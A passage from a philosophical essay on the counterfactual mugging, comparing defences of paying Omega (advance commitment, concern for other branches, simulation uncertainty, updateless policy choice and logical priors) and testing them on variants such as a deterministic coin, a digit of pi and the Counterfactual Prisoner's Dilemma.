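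An agent could value its own chances in this way. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014) discusses representing such preferences by counting the gamble a person faced as part of the outcome she receives. A risk-averse person who ends up with the worst prize in a gamble can then value it more highly than the same prize received for certain, because the gamble gave her a chance of something better. The agent facing Omega would compare "$100 poorer, having had an even chance of $10,000" with "no poorer, having had no chance of anything". If having had the chance is worth more than $100 to the agent, it should pay. It doesn't need to care about an unrealized branch, because having had the chance is a fact about the actual world.

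This agent's case differs from that of Machina's mother in its link to the prediction. When the mother decides what to do after the toss, the risk the children bore is already settled, and she takes it as given. If the agent likewise takes as given what it would have received on heads, whether $10,000 or nothing, paying only makes it $100 poorer. Machina's argument can explain why heads still matters after tails, but not why the agent should treat what would have happened on heads as varying with what it does now. A follower of CDT could therefore accept the whole argument and still refuse to pay.

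Bradley and Stefánsson also leave open how to describe the mother's choice. She might be choosing between finely described outcomes, one of which includes having treated the children fairly, or she might be letting a past benefit guide her, and then her choice would depend on more than what can still happen. Under the first description, her reason is synchronic as long as it works through what she now wants and believes. An agent that has forgotten every earlier plan could still want to have had a chance.

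*An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki 2026) bears on whether preferences like these are coherent. It studies decision-makers who care about what their other options would have led to. A doctor, for example, may think it worse to kill a patient with a new drug than to lose one whom the drug would have saved. Her utility then depends on what would happen both with and without the drug, although she will see only one of those results.

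Critics had argued that such preferences are incoherent, using a game of Russian roulette in which one gun kills with probability 1/6 and the other with probability 1/7. Suppose a person gives full credit for choosing the first gun when only the second would have killed, and half credit for choosing the second when only the first would have killed. If the guns are independent, the first choice scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second scores half of 1/6 × 6/7, which is 3/42, so the person picks the deadlier gun. Koch and colleagues reply that the same scoring can be reasonable in other cases. A judge deciding whether to demand bail might accept a slightly higher rate of rearrest because she thinks it worse to cause a new crime by demanding bail than to fail to prevent one. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if the axioms apply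 to full descriptions of what each option would have led to, and not only to what actually happened.

This result doesn't apply directly to Omega's offer, because the doctor compares different decisions in the same circumstances, while the agent who cares about heads compares different results of the coin. Taken literally, counterfactual utility even counts slightly against paying. One formula that Koch and colleagues discuss, from the economist David Bell, adds the term 1 − exp(−λr) to the money received to represent regret or rejoicing, where r is how much better the chosen option did than the alternative. With λ = 0.003, an agent that pays after tails scores −100.35, and one that refuses scores 0.26. Refusing was already $100 better, and the added term widens the gap slightly.

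However, the method does extend to the mugging. If an outcome can include what would have happened had the agent decided differently, it can also include what would have happened had the coin landed differently. An agent can then rank gambles over these richer outcomes without breaking the axioms. This answers a charge of incoherence, but it is a fairly weak endorsement, because the axioms restrict how preferences fit together and put almost no limits on what to prefer.

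### Whether the concern explains anything

A sceptic may think this merely redescribes paying. Someone can invent a desire to fit any act, so "the agent cares about heads" might mean no more than "the agent pays Omega".

I think this is right if the payment is the only sign of the concern, but an agent with a definite weight chooses differently from an updateless agent in some other cases. Suppose v is 0.05 and Omega lowers the prize from $10,000 to $1,000. The agent now values the prize at $50 and refuses to pay $100 for it. An updateless agent would still pay, for an ex ante gain of $450. Now suppose the prize is $10,000 again, but the coin had only one chance in 200 of landing heads. The updateless agent would refuse, because paying is worth −$49.50 ex ante. An agent that gives unrealized branches a weight of 0.05, however unlikely they were, would pay.

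These differences are a problem for anyone who hopes to derive updateless choice in general from the agent's concern. To match updateless choice in every case, the weight on heads would have to equal the prior odds of heads against tails, which are 1 for a fair coin and 1/199 for the biased one. Beliefs ought to follow the odds, but it is unclear why a desire should follow odds that the agent has since discarded. The second of the 2010 readings, on which the agent's concern for each world never changes, describes such a desire but gives no reason to have it.

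For an agent that has a weight above 0.01 and accepts the link to the prediction, paying is rational much as giving to charity is rational for an altruist. This defence gives no reason to pay to an agent that only wants money it can spend, and it doesn't show that such an agent should acquire the concern.

### Perhaps the agent is the simulation

The other defence is that the agent may have no way to be sure the coin landed tails. It doesn't require the agent to care about unrealized branches. To find out what the agent would do on tails, Omega might run a detailed simulation in which the coin lands tails and Omega asks for $100. The simulated agent would have the same evidence as the real one. An agent that seems to see tails may therefore be inside the simulation, with the real coin showing heads and $10,000 depending on its answer.

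Let s be the agent's credence that it is the simulation. If it is, paying earns the real agent $10,000 and costs nothing real. If it isn't, paying loses $100. Paying is better when

10,000s − 100(1 − s) > 0, that is, when s > 1/101.

A credence of just under 1% that it is being simulated is enough to justify the agent's paying. If Omega runs one simulation after heads and none after tails, each result of the toss leads to exactly one request for money, so even odds of being simulated seem natural. Paying then has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss, and the agent calculates this from its present beliefs.

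CDT can accept this argument, because a simulated agent's answer causes Omega to hand over the prize. Cooper and colleagues make the same calculation for Newcomb's problem, where the agent's answer either fills the box or collects the contents, but not both. An agent who follows CDT and has even credence in being the simulation therefore expects to gain $499,500 more by taking one box than by taking two.

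The same method works if Omega is unreliable. Suppose that, after heads, Omega runs the simulation half the time and otherwise guesses by tossing another coin, so it is right 75% of the time. Requests to the real agent are then twice as common as requests to a simulated one, so s is 1/3, and paying is still worth about $3,267.

All of this assumes that the simulated agent cares about the real agent's money. A simulation that cares only about itself has nothing to gain, because Omega will give the $10,000 to someone else and will probably switch the simulation off. In an online discussion, one defender replied that a self-interested person wants what is best for anyone with her identity, and that a simulation made moments ago surely shares it. A critic answered that continuity with his own future matters to him, since he would not agree to be thrown into the sun in exchange for a perfect simulation.

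Partial concern is enough, though. If s is one half and the simulation values a dollar for the real agent at k times a dollar of its own, paying is worthwhile when k is above 0.01, the same threshold as for concern about heads. The concern is easier to understand here because, if the agent is the simulation, the coin did land heads and the person who receives the money actually exists.

### Two simulations and one prize

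The argument becomes less reliable when Omega runs more than one simulation. In the same discussion, a reader proposed a mugging with a price of $101 on tails and a prize of only $100 on heads. Paying is a bad policy, with an ex ante value of −$0.50. But suppose Omega runs two simulations after heads. The agent may then think itself twice as likely to be a simulation as to be real, which gives

(2/3 × $100) − (1/3 × $101) = $33.

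So it pays, and if it plays this game often, Omega gradually takes its money.

The defender replied that two simulations can't each have the power to win the same prize. Whether this helps depends on how Omega uses the simulations. If Omega picks one at random and goes by its answer, each simulation controls the prize only half the time, so its answer is worth $50 instead of $100. The expected value of paying is then about −$0.33, so the agent correctly refuses.

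The problem returns if Omega pays only when both simulations agree to pay. An agent that expects its counterpart to pay would expect to forfeit the whole $100 by refusing, so paying is again worth $33. An agent that expects its counterpart to refuse expects to win nothing by paying, so it refuses too. Each policy is best for an agent that expects to follow it, so CDT with this rule for assigning credences permits both the good policy of paying and the bad policy of refusing.

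Cooper and colleagues show that this pattern is general. They call a policy ratifiable if an agent that expects to follow it has no reason, by CDT's standard, to depart from it. They combine CDT with "generalised thirding", under which an agent's credence in being at a given point in the problem is proportional to how often, on average, an agent would be there. They prove that, when a predictor's behaviour depends smoothly on the agent's probability of choosing each act, the ex ante best policy is always ratifiable under a suitable extension of this rule. Other policies can be ratifiable too.

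One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between twins, in which one twin has to make her choice twice, with no memory of the first time. The other twin's best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 88%. That policy is ratifiable, but so is never cooperating, and so is cooperating about 36% of the time, which is the worst policy she could follow. CDT can therefore rationalise the ex ante best policy but doesn't single it out, so an agent that already expects to do badly may find no reason to change.

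The method also cannot handle every predictor. An Omega might reward only agents certain to pay, and give nothing to one that would pay 99.9% of the time. It could not do this by sampling the agent's answers in any fixed number of simulations, because an agent that pays 99.9% of the time would sometimes pay in all of them. Cooper and colleagues prove that for some problems with sudden jumps like this, no reasonable theory of self-locating belief makes the ex ante best policy ratifiable. A theory is reasonable in their sense, roughly, if it has the agent give some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that has no chance of arising.

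### A different case from Nesov's

The simulation defence makes the right answer depend on how Omega predicts. Omega could study the agent's brain and prove a theorem about what it will do, without creating anything that the agent could be. The payoffs would be the same, but the defence would no longer give the agent a reason to pay. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even then, since perhaps something only has to behave as the agent does to be a copy of it. This extends the defence to proofs, but it relies on a strained sense of "belief". An agent may reasonably wonder whether it is a simulated person, but it is harder to see what it would mean for it to wonder whether it is a step in a proof.

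A further case from the same online discussion separates the simulation's effect on the money from its effect on the agent's beliefs. Suppose that Omega predicts without simulating anyone, but the agent has a penniless friend called Bill. If the coin lands heads, Bill will create a simulation of the agent that seems to see tails and hear a request for $100. Nothing Bill does affects Omega or the money. The agent has to give some credence, say one half, to being Bill's simulation, and therefore to heads.

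For a follower of CDT, paying is then worth −$50, since Bill's simulation can't cause Omega to do anything. For a follower of EDT, it is worth $4,950, because heads is possible again and paying is evidence of a favourable prediction. Bill's simulation makes heads possible, as Omega's does, but unlike Omega's it gives the agent no causal influence on the prize. A defender who relies on EDT therefore has to accept the odd result that a friend with no money and no influence over Omega can give someone a reason to hand over $100.

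The larger difficulty is that the defence changes the story. In Nesov's case the agent *knows* that the coin landed tails and that Omega is honest. If the agent might be a simulation, it doesn't know that the coin landed tails, and Omega may be telling it something false about the real coin. Demski considers a rule for constructing decision problems that would make this uncertainty explicit. Omega could imagine only agents who realize that they might be imaginary, so an agent would know that the coin *appears* to have landed tails and would have to judge how likely that was to be true. Under that rule, an agent that updates in the ordinary way and cares enough about the real agent can pay, because it hasn't ruled out heads.

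One possible defense of the change is that no actual person who believed in a being like Omega could be certain enough of tails to bring s below 1/101. That may be true, and it would give such a person a good reason to pay. But an agent with the knowledge Nesov gives it must set s to zero, and then paying is worth −$100 again.

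## Cases with no earlier self and coins that could not have landed otherwise

An agent who hands Omega $100 could give any of the defences of paying as its reason, but changing the details of the case separates most of them. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* gives four reasons why someone who isn't already an updateless agent might act like one. They might have committed themselves in advance, by becoming Son of X. They might care about how things go in other possible worlds, or suspect that they are inside Omega's simulation. These three reasons leave the person's original decision theory in place. Fourth, they might give up on updateful theories, because each seems to give bad advice in some case, and adopt updateless choice directly.

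The essay's author thinks the best reason to give up on updateful theories is that they rely on anthropic reasoning, which is reasoning from the fact that one exists and is in a certain position. For example, an agent that follows EDT and favours hypotheses on which more observers share its position will sometimes accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens.

The answers justify ignoring different kinds of facts. According to the essay, committing in advance is relatively unproblematic, but it can't justify ignoring anything the agent knew from the start. Caring about other worlds can justify ignoring a fact about the world that the agent has always known, but it can justify ignoring a mathematical fact only if the agent also cares about impossible worlds. Suspecting that it is being simulated can lead an agent to pay, but the author calls the other implications of this suspicion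 "a pretty big mess".

The essay defines updatelessness as doing what one would have wanted to commit to ex ante. This covers both the commitment an agent *would have made* and the choice of a policy using its prior, and the essay doesn't separate them. The two are very close, but a CDT agent can sometimes use one and not the other.

### An agent with no past

Suppose Omega tosses the coin first and builds the agent afterwards. The agent starts life with $100, knowing the rules of the deal and how the coin landed. On tails, Omega asks for the $100. On heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the agent started life knowing that the coin landed tails.

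This agent has made no commitment, and becoming Son of X now wouldn't give it a reason to pay. If actual commitment is the only reason to pay, it should refuse.

If an agent had no earlier self, it is harder to say what it would have committed to. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) reports that updateless theorists disagree about how far back to place the imagined commitment. Some place it before the agent existed, because others may have studied its design when deciding whether to create it. The essay objects that the agent would then be choosing with no knowledge of the universe beyond what it could work out by pure reason, so any mistake in its prior could mislead it permanently. The essay considers it more sensible to start when the agent is created, or shortly afterwards, when it knows some basic facts. But an agent created knowing that the coin landed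 tails would then refuse to pay.

Choosing a policy from a prior raises the same difficulty. This agent never thought heads had an even chance. If its prior is the first set of probabilities it had, heads has probability zero and paying is worth −$100. Paying is worth $4,950 only if the prior can be one the agent never held, such as the probabilities it ought to have without evidence.

Concern for the other branch doesn't depend on having a past. An agent that gives heads a weight above one hundredth, and accepts that its choice is evidence of Omega's prediction, should pay even on its first day. *Disentangling four motivations* adds that an agent that cares only about worlds that exist must also give enough credence to there being a world in which it was born on the winning side. The simulation defence also works for a new agent, even one that follows CDT, as long as the agent is slightly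 less than certain that the coin landed tails.

So if paying seems right here, actual commitment can't be the whole reason for it. Someone might instead think that Nesov's agent should pay but this one should refuse, which would suggest that their judgment depends on the agent's history. Unlike the new agent, Nesov's agent lived through a time when the deal would have been good for it, even though it had never heard of Omega.

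### When Omega has already made its prediction

If Omega makes its prediction on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and the coin lands tails on Wednesday, Son of EDT can still pay but Son of CDT cannot, because Tuesday's rewriting has a different value under each parent theory.

Let r be the probability that Omega predicted on Monday that the agent would pay. On Tuesday, committing to pay is worth 5,000r − 50 dollars and committing to refuse is worth 5,000r dollars. A CDT agent treats r as fixed, so it does not commit to paying in this deal.

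An agent that follows EDT lets r vary with what it does. Suppose it thinks Omega made a favourable prediction for 90% of the agents who go on to commit to paying, and for 40% of those who don't. Committing to pay is then worth 5,000 × (0.9 − 0.4) − 50 = $2,450 more than committing to refuse. Committing to pay is worthwhile whenever it raises r by more than one percentage point.

Son of EDT is still not the same as an updateless agent. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden imagines Alice and Bob each choosing a program to play a game for them. Each program can pay $1 to send the other player $10. Alice can choose a program that always keeps its dollar or an updateless one that uses her prior and follows EDT. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will choose an updateless program, and that two updateless programs would almost certainly act alike. The updateless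 program would send the money, because it would calculate an expected gain of (0.5 × $10) − $1 = $4. But Alice's choice of program gives her no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. Since she follows EDT, she expects the updateless program to cost her $1 for nothing, so she chooses the one that keeps its dollar.

Finnveden's example shows that an EDT agent designs its successor around its own correlations, not the successor's. It doesn't show that Son of EDT would refuse Omega, because Finnveden assumes that no player can predict another. In the mugging, Son of EDT's choice depends on whether *Tuesday's rewriting* was evidence of Monday's prediction. If the agent rewrote itself because of a chance remark that Omega couldn't have foreseen, the rewriting may not have been evidence, in which case Son of EDT would refuse too.

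An appeal to hypothetical commitment avoids the problem, because the agent can imagine committing itself on Sunday. Even a follower of CDT would have committed to paying before the scan, so on this view it should pay on Wednesday, although its actual commitment on Tuesday gives it no reason to. Policy choice doesn't help such an agent in the same way. If it accepts only causal links, it will think its policy on Wednesday has no effect on Monday's prediction, and it will refuse to pay even if it gives heads an even chance. An agent that accepts a non-causal link between its policy and the prediction should pay.

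The order of events doesn't affect the other two defences. An EDT agent pays if it cares enough about the heads case, while an orthodox CDT agent refuses however much it cares. If Omega made its prediction by simulation, the simulated agent lived through an apparent Tuesday and Wednesday on Monday, while Omega was making the prediction. An agent that might be that simulation can think of its answer as causing the prediction, so even a CDT agent can have a reason to pay.

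### A coin settled long ago

In the postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, the coin is deterministic, so it was always going to land tails. Schmied thinks this version favours his commitment theory over functional decision theory as many people understand it. His reason is again that updating on tails rules out heads, which is true of any coin.

Determinism also makes no difference to the value of a commitment. Suppose someone tossed the coin a century ago and sealed the result in a box. An agent that doesn't know the result, and commits before Omega makes its prediction, can still expect to gain $4,950. The even odds describe its ignorance of the result, which would be the same if the coin had yet to land. The same is true of a hypothetical commitment, and of a policy chosen from a prior that gives heads an even chance. Determinism doesn't undermine the simulation defence either, because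 a simulated agent would see tails even if the real coin was always going to land heads.

Determinism matters mainly to an agent that pays out of concern for other branches. If a quantum event decides a fair toss and many-worlds physics is true, half of the branches contain a counterpart who can spend Omega's $10,000. An agent that cares about its counterparts as much as itself has a strong reason to pay. But if the coin lands heads in only one branch in a million, the prize is worth one cent when weighted by its share of the branches. The cost is still almost $100, so the agent should refuse.

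An agent that cares about possible worlds in general can still pay. The coin lands heads in a possible world with slightly different starting conditions, and this agent can care about that world even if it isn't a branch of its own universe. Some agents might instead value having had a real chance of winning, as Machina's mother values the fair toss between her children. They lose their reason to pay if physics settling the result in advance means they never had that chance.

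### A digit of pi

Nesov's sequel, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009), replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, provided it predicted that the agent would pay on learning that the digit was even. Nesov wanted to attack the intuition that a coin could land either way while a mathematical truth could not be otherwise. The deterministic coin also had only one possible result, given how the universe started. But a universe that started differently could have produced heads, whereas no universe could make this digit odd.

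With a coin, Omega can make its prediction by simulating an agent that sees tails. It isn't obvious how Omega could do the same with the 10,001st digit, which is 5. Omega needs to know what the agent would do if that digit were even, but an agent that calculates the digit for itself will get 5. Nesov answers that Omega performs "surgery" on the agent's program. It finds the step that works out whether the digit is odd or even, replaces the result with "even", and runs the rest of the program to see whether the agent pays.

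One reader asked how Omega would do this for the claim that 1 is even, arguing that there is no objective fact about what an agent would do if 1 were even, so the prediction would depend on how someone had programmed Omega. There is, however, an objective fact about what the agent would do if Omega *told* it that a digit was even, since Omega could tell it so and watch. Nesov replied that the idea was the same, though changing the parity of 1 would be much harder because so much of what the agent knows depends on it.

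Martín Soto makes a related objection in a passage quoted in the discussion of *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*. An agent can check what Omega tells it about the digit, so to hide a lie, Omega would have to falsify some of the agent's calculations. Soto sees no principled way to decide which ones. This difficulty doesn't arise for a coin, because the agent can't calculate how it landed.

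Even so, there is a strong argument for building agents that pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) describes an AI that must write a program to face the mugging on its behalf. The AI can't work out the millionth digit of pi, but the program will be able to. For the AI, writing a program that pays is equivalent to accepting a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. At even odds that bet is worth $4,950, so the AI writes a program that pays. But when Omega approaches the program, the program will find it as obvious that the digit is even as that 2 + 2 = 4.

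*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 write-up from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the conflict using two agents. A "stupid" agent that can't calculate the digit should pay, and a "smart" one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. Yet a stupid agent that had to write a smart one would make it pay. The write-up proposes that an agent should inherit from its creators a *logical prior* that gives some probability to false mathematical claims the creators couldn't rule out.

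Under the proposal, an agent with such a prior avoids foolish bets because it chooses which program to run instead of which answer to give. Suppose someone offers it $10 if the digit is odd, in return for $9 if it is even. The prior treats odd and even as equally likely, so accepting without calculating the digit is worth 50 cents. By the same prior, a program that calculates the digit and bets only if it is odd is worth $5, so the agent runs that one. In the mugging, it still runs a program that pays.

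*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) suggests a more workable substitute based on a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the early probabilities to choose a policy, which determines how the agent uses the inductor's later results.

*Existing UDTs test the limits* objects to carrying updatelessness this far because an agent that keeps using its early mathematical beliefs could follow a bad strategy forever if those beliefs were wrong. The worry is reasonable. An agent can reduce the risk by doing more mathematics before it chooses its policy, but the longer it waits, the more muggings it will refuse.

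The defences lead to different conclusions about the digit. An agent that committed itself to paying before it knew the digit should pay, because the commitment was worth $4,950 at the time, but an agent that knew the digit from the start had no reason to commit itself.

Hypothetical commitment and policy choice both depend on how much mathematics the agent sets aside. An earlier self that couldn't calculate the digit would have committed to paying. But standard probability theory gives every mathematical truth a probability of one. If the prior belongs to an ideal reasoner with no evidence about the world, that reasoner is already certain of the digit, and paying is worth −$100 even ex ante.

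An agent that cares only about possible worlds has no odd-digit world to care about here, since the digit is odd in no possible world. *Disentangling four motivations* calls concern for impossible worlds "nonsensical", but mentions that there may be other possible worlds in which Omega pays out on even digits, and that the agent's choice may be evidence about what happens in them. Paying would then benefit someone in a possible world, but the agent would need a reason to think that Omega pays out on even digits in some worlds.

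The simulation defence may not apply to all of these coins. One of Nesov's readers suggested that an agent that calculates "even" should ask whether the digit really is even or whether Omega has altered the agent's program. A contributor to the *stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* discussion makes a similar point about ordinary reasoning. Calculating a digit takes time, so a person can't check every step at once and might be a deluded version of herself in a world where the digit is odd. An agent therefore has a reason to pay if it thinks the chance that it is such a simulation is more than 1 in 101. That is fairly plausible for the 10,000th digit of pi and very implausible for 1 = 1.

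### What the pattern of verdicts supports

The table shows the results on the assumption that agents who choose a policy, or who care about other branches, accept a link between their choice and Omega's prediction. "Disputed" marks cells where people who accept the same defence can disagree.

| | No earlier self | Prediction came first | Coin settled long ago | Digit of pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
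| Actual commitment | Refuse | Disputed: Son of EDT can pay, Son of CDT refuses | Pay, if committed before learning the result | Pay, if committed before learning the digit |
| Hypothetical commitment | Disputed: pay only if the imagined commitment can predate the agent | Pay | Pay | Disputed: pay only if the imagined self doesn't know the digit |
| Policy choice from a prior | Disputed: pay only if the prior can be one the agent never held | Pay | Pay | Disputed: pay only if the prior leaves the digit open |
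| Concern for other branches | Pay | Pay | Disputed: pay if merely possible worlds matter | Refuse, unless impossible worlds matter |
| Simulation | Pay | Pay | Pay | Disputed: pay if Omega could have falsified the calculation |

Hypothetical commitment and policy choice differ only for agents that reject the link. For agents that accept it, both raise the same question of whether an agent must once have held the beliefs it judges from. The other defences are clearly different theories. Someone who commits in advance and someone who cares about possible worlds may both pay Nesov's Omega, but they will disagree about whether an agent with no past should pay, and often about whether to pay when a digit of pi replaces the coin toss.

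Many people feel that an agent should pay over a coin, even a deterministic one, but not over a fact like 1 = 1. Pure updatelessness, which sets aside mathematical knowledge along with everything else, doesn't explain this difference. Concern for possible worlds explains it well, because only the coin has a possible world in which the agent wins. But the same verdicts follow from choosing a policy by a prior that already contains all of mathematics, so they don't show that the agent must be acting out of that concern.

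A digit that the agent can't calculate helps separate these explanations. If possible worlds are what matters, the agent should refuse to pay over the 10,000th digit of pi just as firmly as over 1 = 1, because both winning branches are impossible. An agent choosing from a prior that contains all of mathematics would also refuse. But according to the MIRI write-up, an agent that can't calculate the digit should pay, which seems at least as natural as refusing. If that is right, the verdict depends on what the agent can work out for itself, not on what is possible. It would best fit a policy chosen from a prior that includes the mathematics the agent can do but excludes what Omega has told it.

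A comment on *Disentangling four motivations* offers a way to defend paying even when the agent knows the digit. Suppose one agent knows that a certain digit of pi is odd, a hypothetical second agent "knows" it is even, and a third doesn't know. The first agent has no reason to deal directly with the second, which couldn't exist. But the third has to take both of them seriously, and the first can take the third seriously, so all three could settle on a shared policy. In the mugging, an agent that knows the digit is even would pay as its part of such an agreement.

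This reply avoids any direct concern for impossible worlds, and it doesn't tie the agent to one prior for everything it does. But it is less clear why the agent that knows the digit should join. The ignorant agent hopes to gain if the digit is odd, but the knowing agent can see that neither will ever collect. It might join if it expected similar deals over other digits, some of which it would win, but Nesov's conditions rule out repeated deals. Otherwise it would be keeping to terms it would have accepted when it knew less, which again appeals to hypothetical commitment.

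## Whether a lower average payoff shows that refusing is irrational

The simplest argument for paying Omega is that payers end up richer on average. Suppose 1,000 agents who would pay on tails and 1,000 who would refuse each take part once, with a separate coin toss for each agent. About 500 of the payers collect $10,000 and about 500 lose $100, so the payers gain around $4.95 million in total. The refusers gain nothing, which would be odd if refusing were the rational choice.

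### From an average to an act

In premises, the argument is:

1. In Omega's deal, agents who pay on tails average $4,950 and agents who refuse average $0.
2. If one way of choosing earns more on average than another in the same deal, it is the better way of choosing.
3. In every situation, a rational agent does what the best way of choosing prescribes there.
4. So an agent that has seen tails should pay.

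Premise 1 is arithmetic. If "better" in premise 2 means better to have before the toss, a refuser can accept that premise. But premise 3 then treats an average over two branches as a reason for an agent that knows which branch it is in, and the refuser has no reason to accept premise 3. If "better" instead means a better guide to what to do after tails, the refuser will reject premise 2.

The comparison between the two groups also depends on whom it includes. Among the agents that Omega asks for money, about 500 payers lose $100 each and about 500 refusers lose nothing. These agents are in the same position as the one now deciding, and among them the refusers are richer. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, everyone faces the same closed box and the one-boxers still come out ahead.

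Philosophers call this argument "why ain'cha rich?", and followers of CDT usually reply that a predictor who rewards irrationality will make irrational people rich. Meacham finds that reply unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent. He thinks the argument has force when an ideal follower of a theory can expect beforehand to end up richer by doing one thing, but then does another. Followers of CDT and EDT are in that position if they hear about Omega's deal before the toss and before Omega examines them. But Meacham says the argument doesn't apply to an agent that has always known what is in both of Newcomb's boxes, since it never expected one-boxing to make it rich. Similarly, Nesov's agent never expected to gain by paying, because it learned of the deal and the result of the toss at the same time.

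No standard decision theory wins the most on average in every case. Meacham describes a case from Arntzenius in which an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether it will win the bet. An agent that follows EDT bets on the Red Sox whatever it hears, because a winning bet then wins $2 instead of $1 and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. It therefore expects to finish $7 down, while an agent that follows CDT ignores the prediction, bets on the Yankees and expects to finish $7 up.

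MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that which theory brings the highest payoff depends on what the world is like. For example, functional decision theory (FDT) would be a poor theory to follow if people burned its followers at the stake. Yudkowsky and Soares try to exclude such cases by comparing theories only on "fair" problems, in which the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour in the problem itself, but they admit that they can't define this class precisely. Demski gives a more exact answer, that an updateless agent does best in expected value by its own prior. This is true because of how the theory defines the right choice, so it won't persuade someone who rejects the prior as a standard.

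Chris Leong, who thinks agents should pay, has called the appeal to averages circular. The average includes the $10,000 on heads, and the dispute is about whether that money should count for an agent that has seen tails. In an online exchange, a defender of the argument replied that people do decision theory before they face the choices it guides, when both results are still possible. This is a good reason to become someone who will pay in future muggings. But the defender also conceded that an agent might reasonably refuse a finite number of muggings before it settled on paying, and Omega asks Nesov's agent only once.

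### Eve and the ability to bind

Followers of standard decision theory can accept that they do worse on average but deny that they are at fault. *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding* (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, 2003) defends a position of this kind with a case called Satan's Apple. God expels Eve from Eden if she takes infinitely many pieces of an apple, yet she seems to do better by taking each piece, whatever she does about the others.

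Arntzenius and colleagues think this reasoning is mistaken if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. It would work for a finite choice. Suppose someone is choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and her green trousers go better with everything than any other pair. Some outfit is best, and it must include the green trousers. But Eve has no best set of pieces, because she can improve any finite set by adding one more. So even though each piece is worth adding, it doesn't follow that she should take them all, and she should instead choose some large finite number.

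If Satan offers the pieces one at a time, Eve's best choice depends on how much control she has over her later choices. If she can bind herself to stop after a million pieces, she can stay in Eden with most of the apple. If she believes taking the first piece would make her take all the rest, and refusing it would make her refuse them all, she should refuse it. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she is sure her choices never influence her later ones, she must take every piece to be rational.

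Arntzenius and colleagues try to make this conclusion easier to accept by replacing Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so he should tell her to take piece 37. Together the advisers get Eve expelled, but none of them has made a mistake. On this view, agents like Eve suffer "not for their irrationality, but for their inability to self bind". They also reject any further norm that would condemn her sequence of choices as a whole. They argue that such a norm could not motivate anyone, because people face particular decisions at particular times.

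An agent that refuses Omega can use the same defence. It does worse than payers on average because it had no chance to bind itself before the toss.

This defence doesn't excuse every agent. Arntzenius and colleagues discuss Fred, who will win a big prize if he says "1" on infinitely many occasions. No single answer affects whether he wins, so he is indifferent each time, and he says "0" throughout. They think that if Fred could have made winning more likely by forming an intention at the start, it was irrational of him not to. By the same reasoning, an agent that hears about Omega the day before and could commit itself to paying, but doesn't, can be at fault. Nesov's agent had no chance to commit itself beforehand.

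Meacham calls the assumption behind the defence the Binding Principle: if a theory has a counterintuitive result only for agents who can't bind themselves, that result doesn't count against the theory. He rejects it because it resembles a poor excuse for CDT in the case Death in Damascus. A man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death, who is very good at predicting people, is waiting in the city where he expects the man to go. Whichever city the man expects to choose, the other would be better according to CDT. Some defenders of CDT excuse this result by saying that the difficulty goes away if the man can choose at random in a way that Death can't predict.

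Meacham thinks this reply changes the subject. With an unpredictable coin the man has a 50% chance of survival, and without one he has almost none, so these are two different decision problems. Good advice in one doesn't make up for bad advice in the other. He points out that omniscience would be useful too, but that doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to people who aren't omniscient. Likewise, Eve would be fine if she could bind herself, but she can't.

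He accepts a weaker principle, that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. This principle doesn't protect standard decision theory from blame, because Eve can stay in Eden without binding herself if she follows cohesive decision theory.

Meacham is right that the Binding Principle doesn't adequately justify Eve's choices. But Arntzenius and colleagues also argue that each of her choices is best when she makes it, and that a person never has to choose a whole sequence of choices. That argument doesn't need the principle, but it also has uncomfortable results. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* points out that agents like Eve are vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves a person poorer, even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

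The Binding Principle matters less for the mugging, because a refuser needs an excuse only if refusing is counterintuitive, and many people find it sensible to keep the $100 once the coin has landed tails. The principle also wouldn't excuse CDT if Omega has already examined the agent, because a follower of CDT would then decline to bind itself even if it could.

### A prize in the branch that happened

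The argument from payoffs would be stronger if payers also came out ahead on tails. Leong and another LessWrong contributor independently thought of a case in which payers come out ahead on both results, the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells the agent how it landed, and asks for $100 either way. Omega then pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result.

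| Policy | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both results | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both results | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays ends up with $9,900 whether the coin lands heads or tails, and an agent that always refuses ends up with nothing. The payer does better in both branches, so comparing the two agents doesn't require averaging. A refuser who dismisses heads as irrelevant because the coin landed tails is still $9,900 poorer than the payer in the tails world, which is the only one it cares about.

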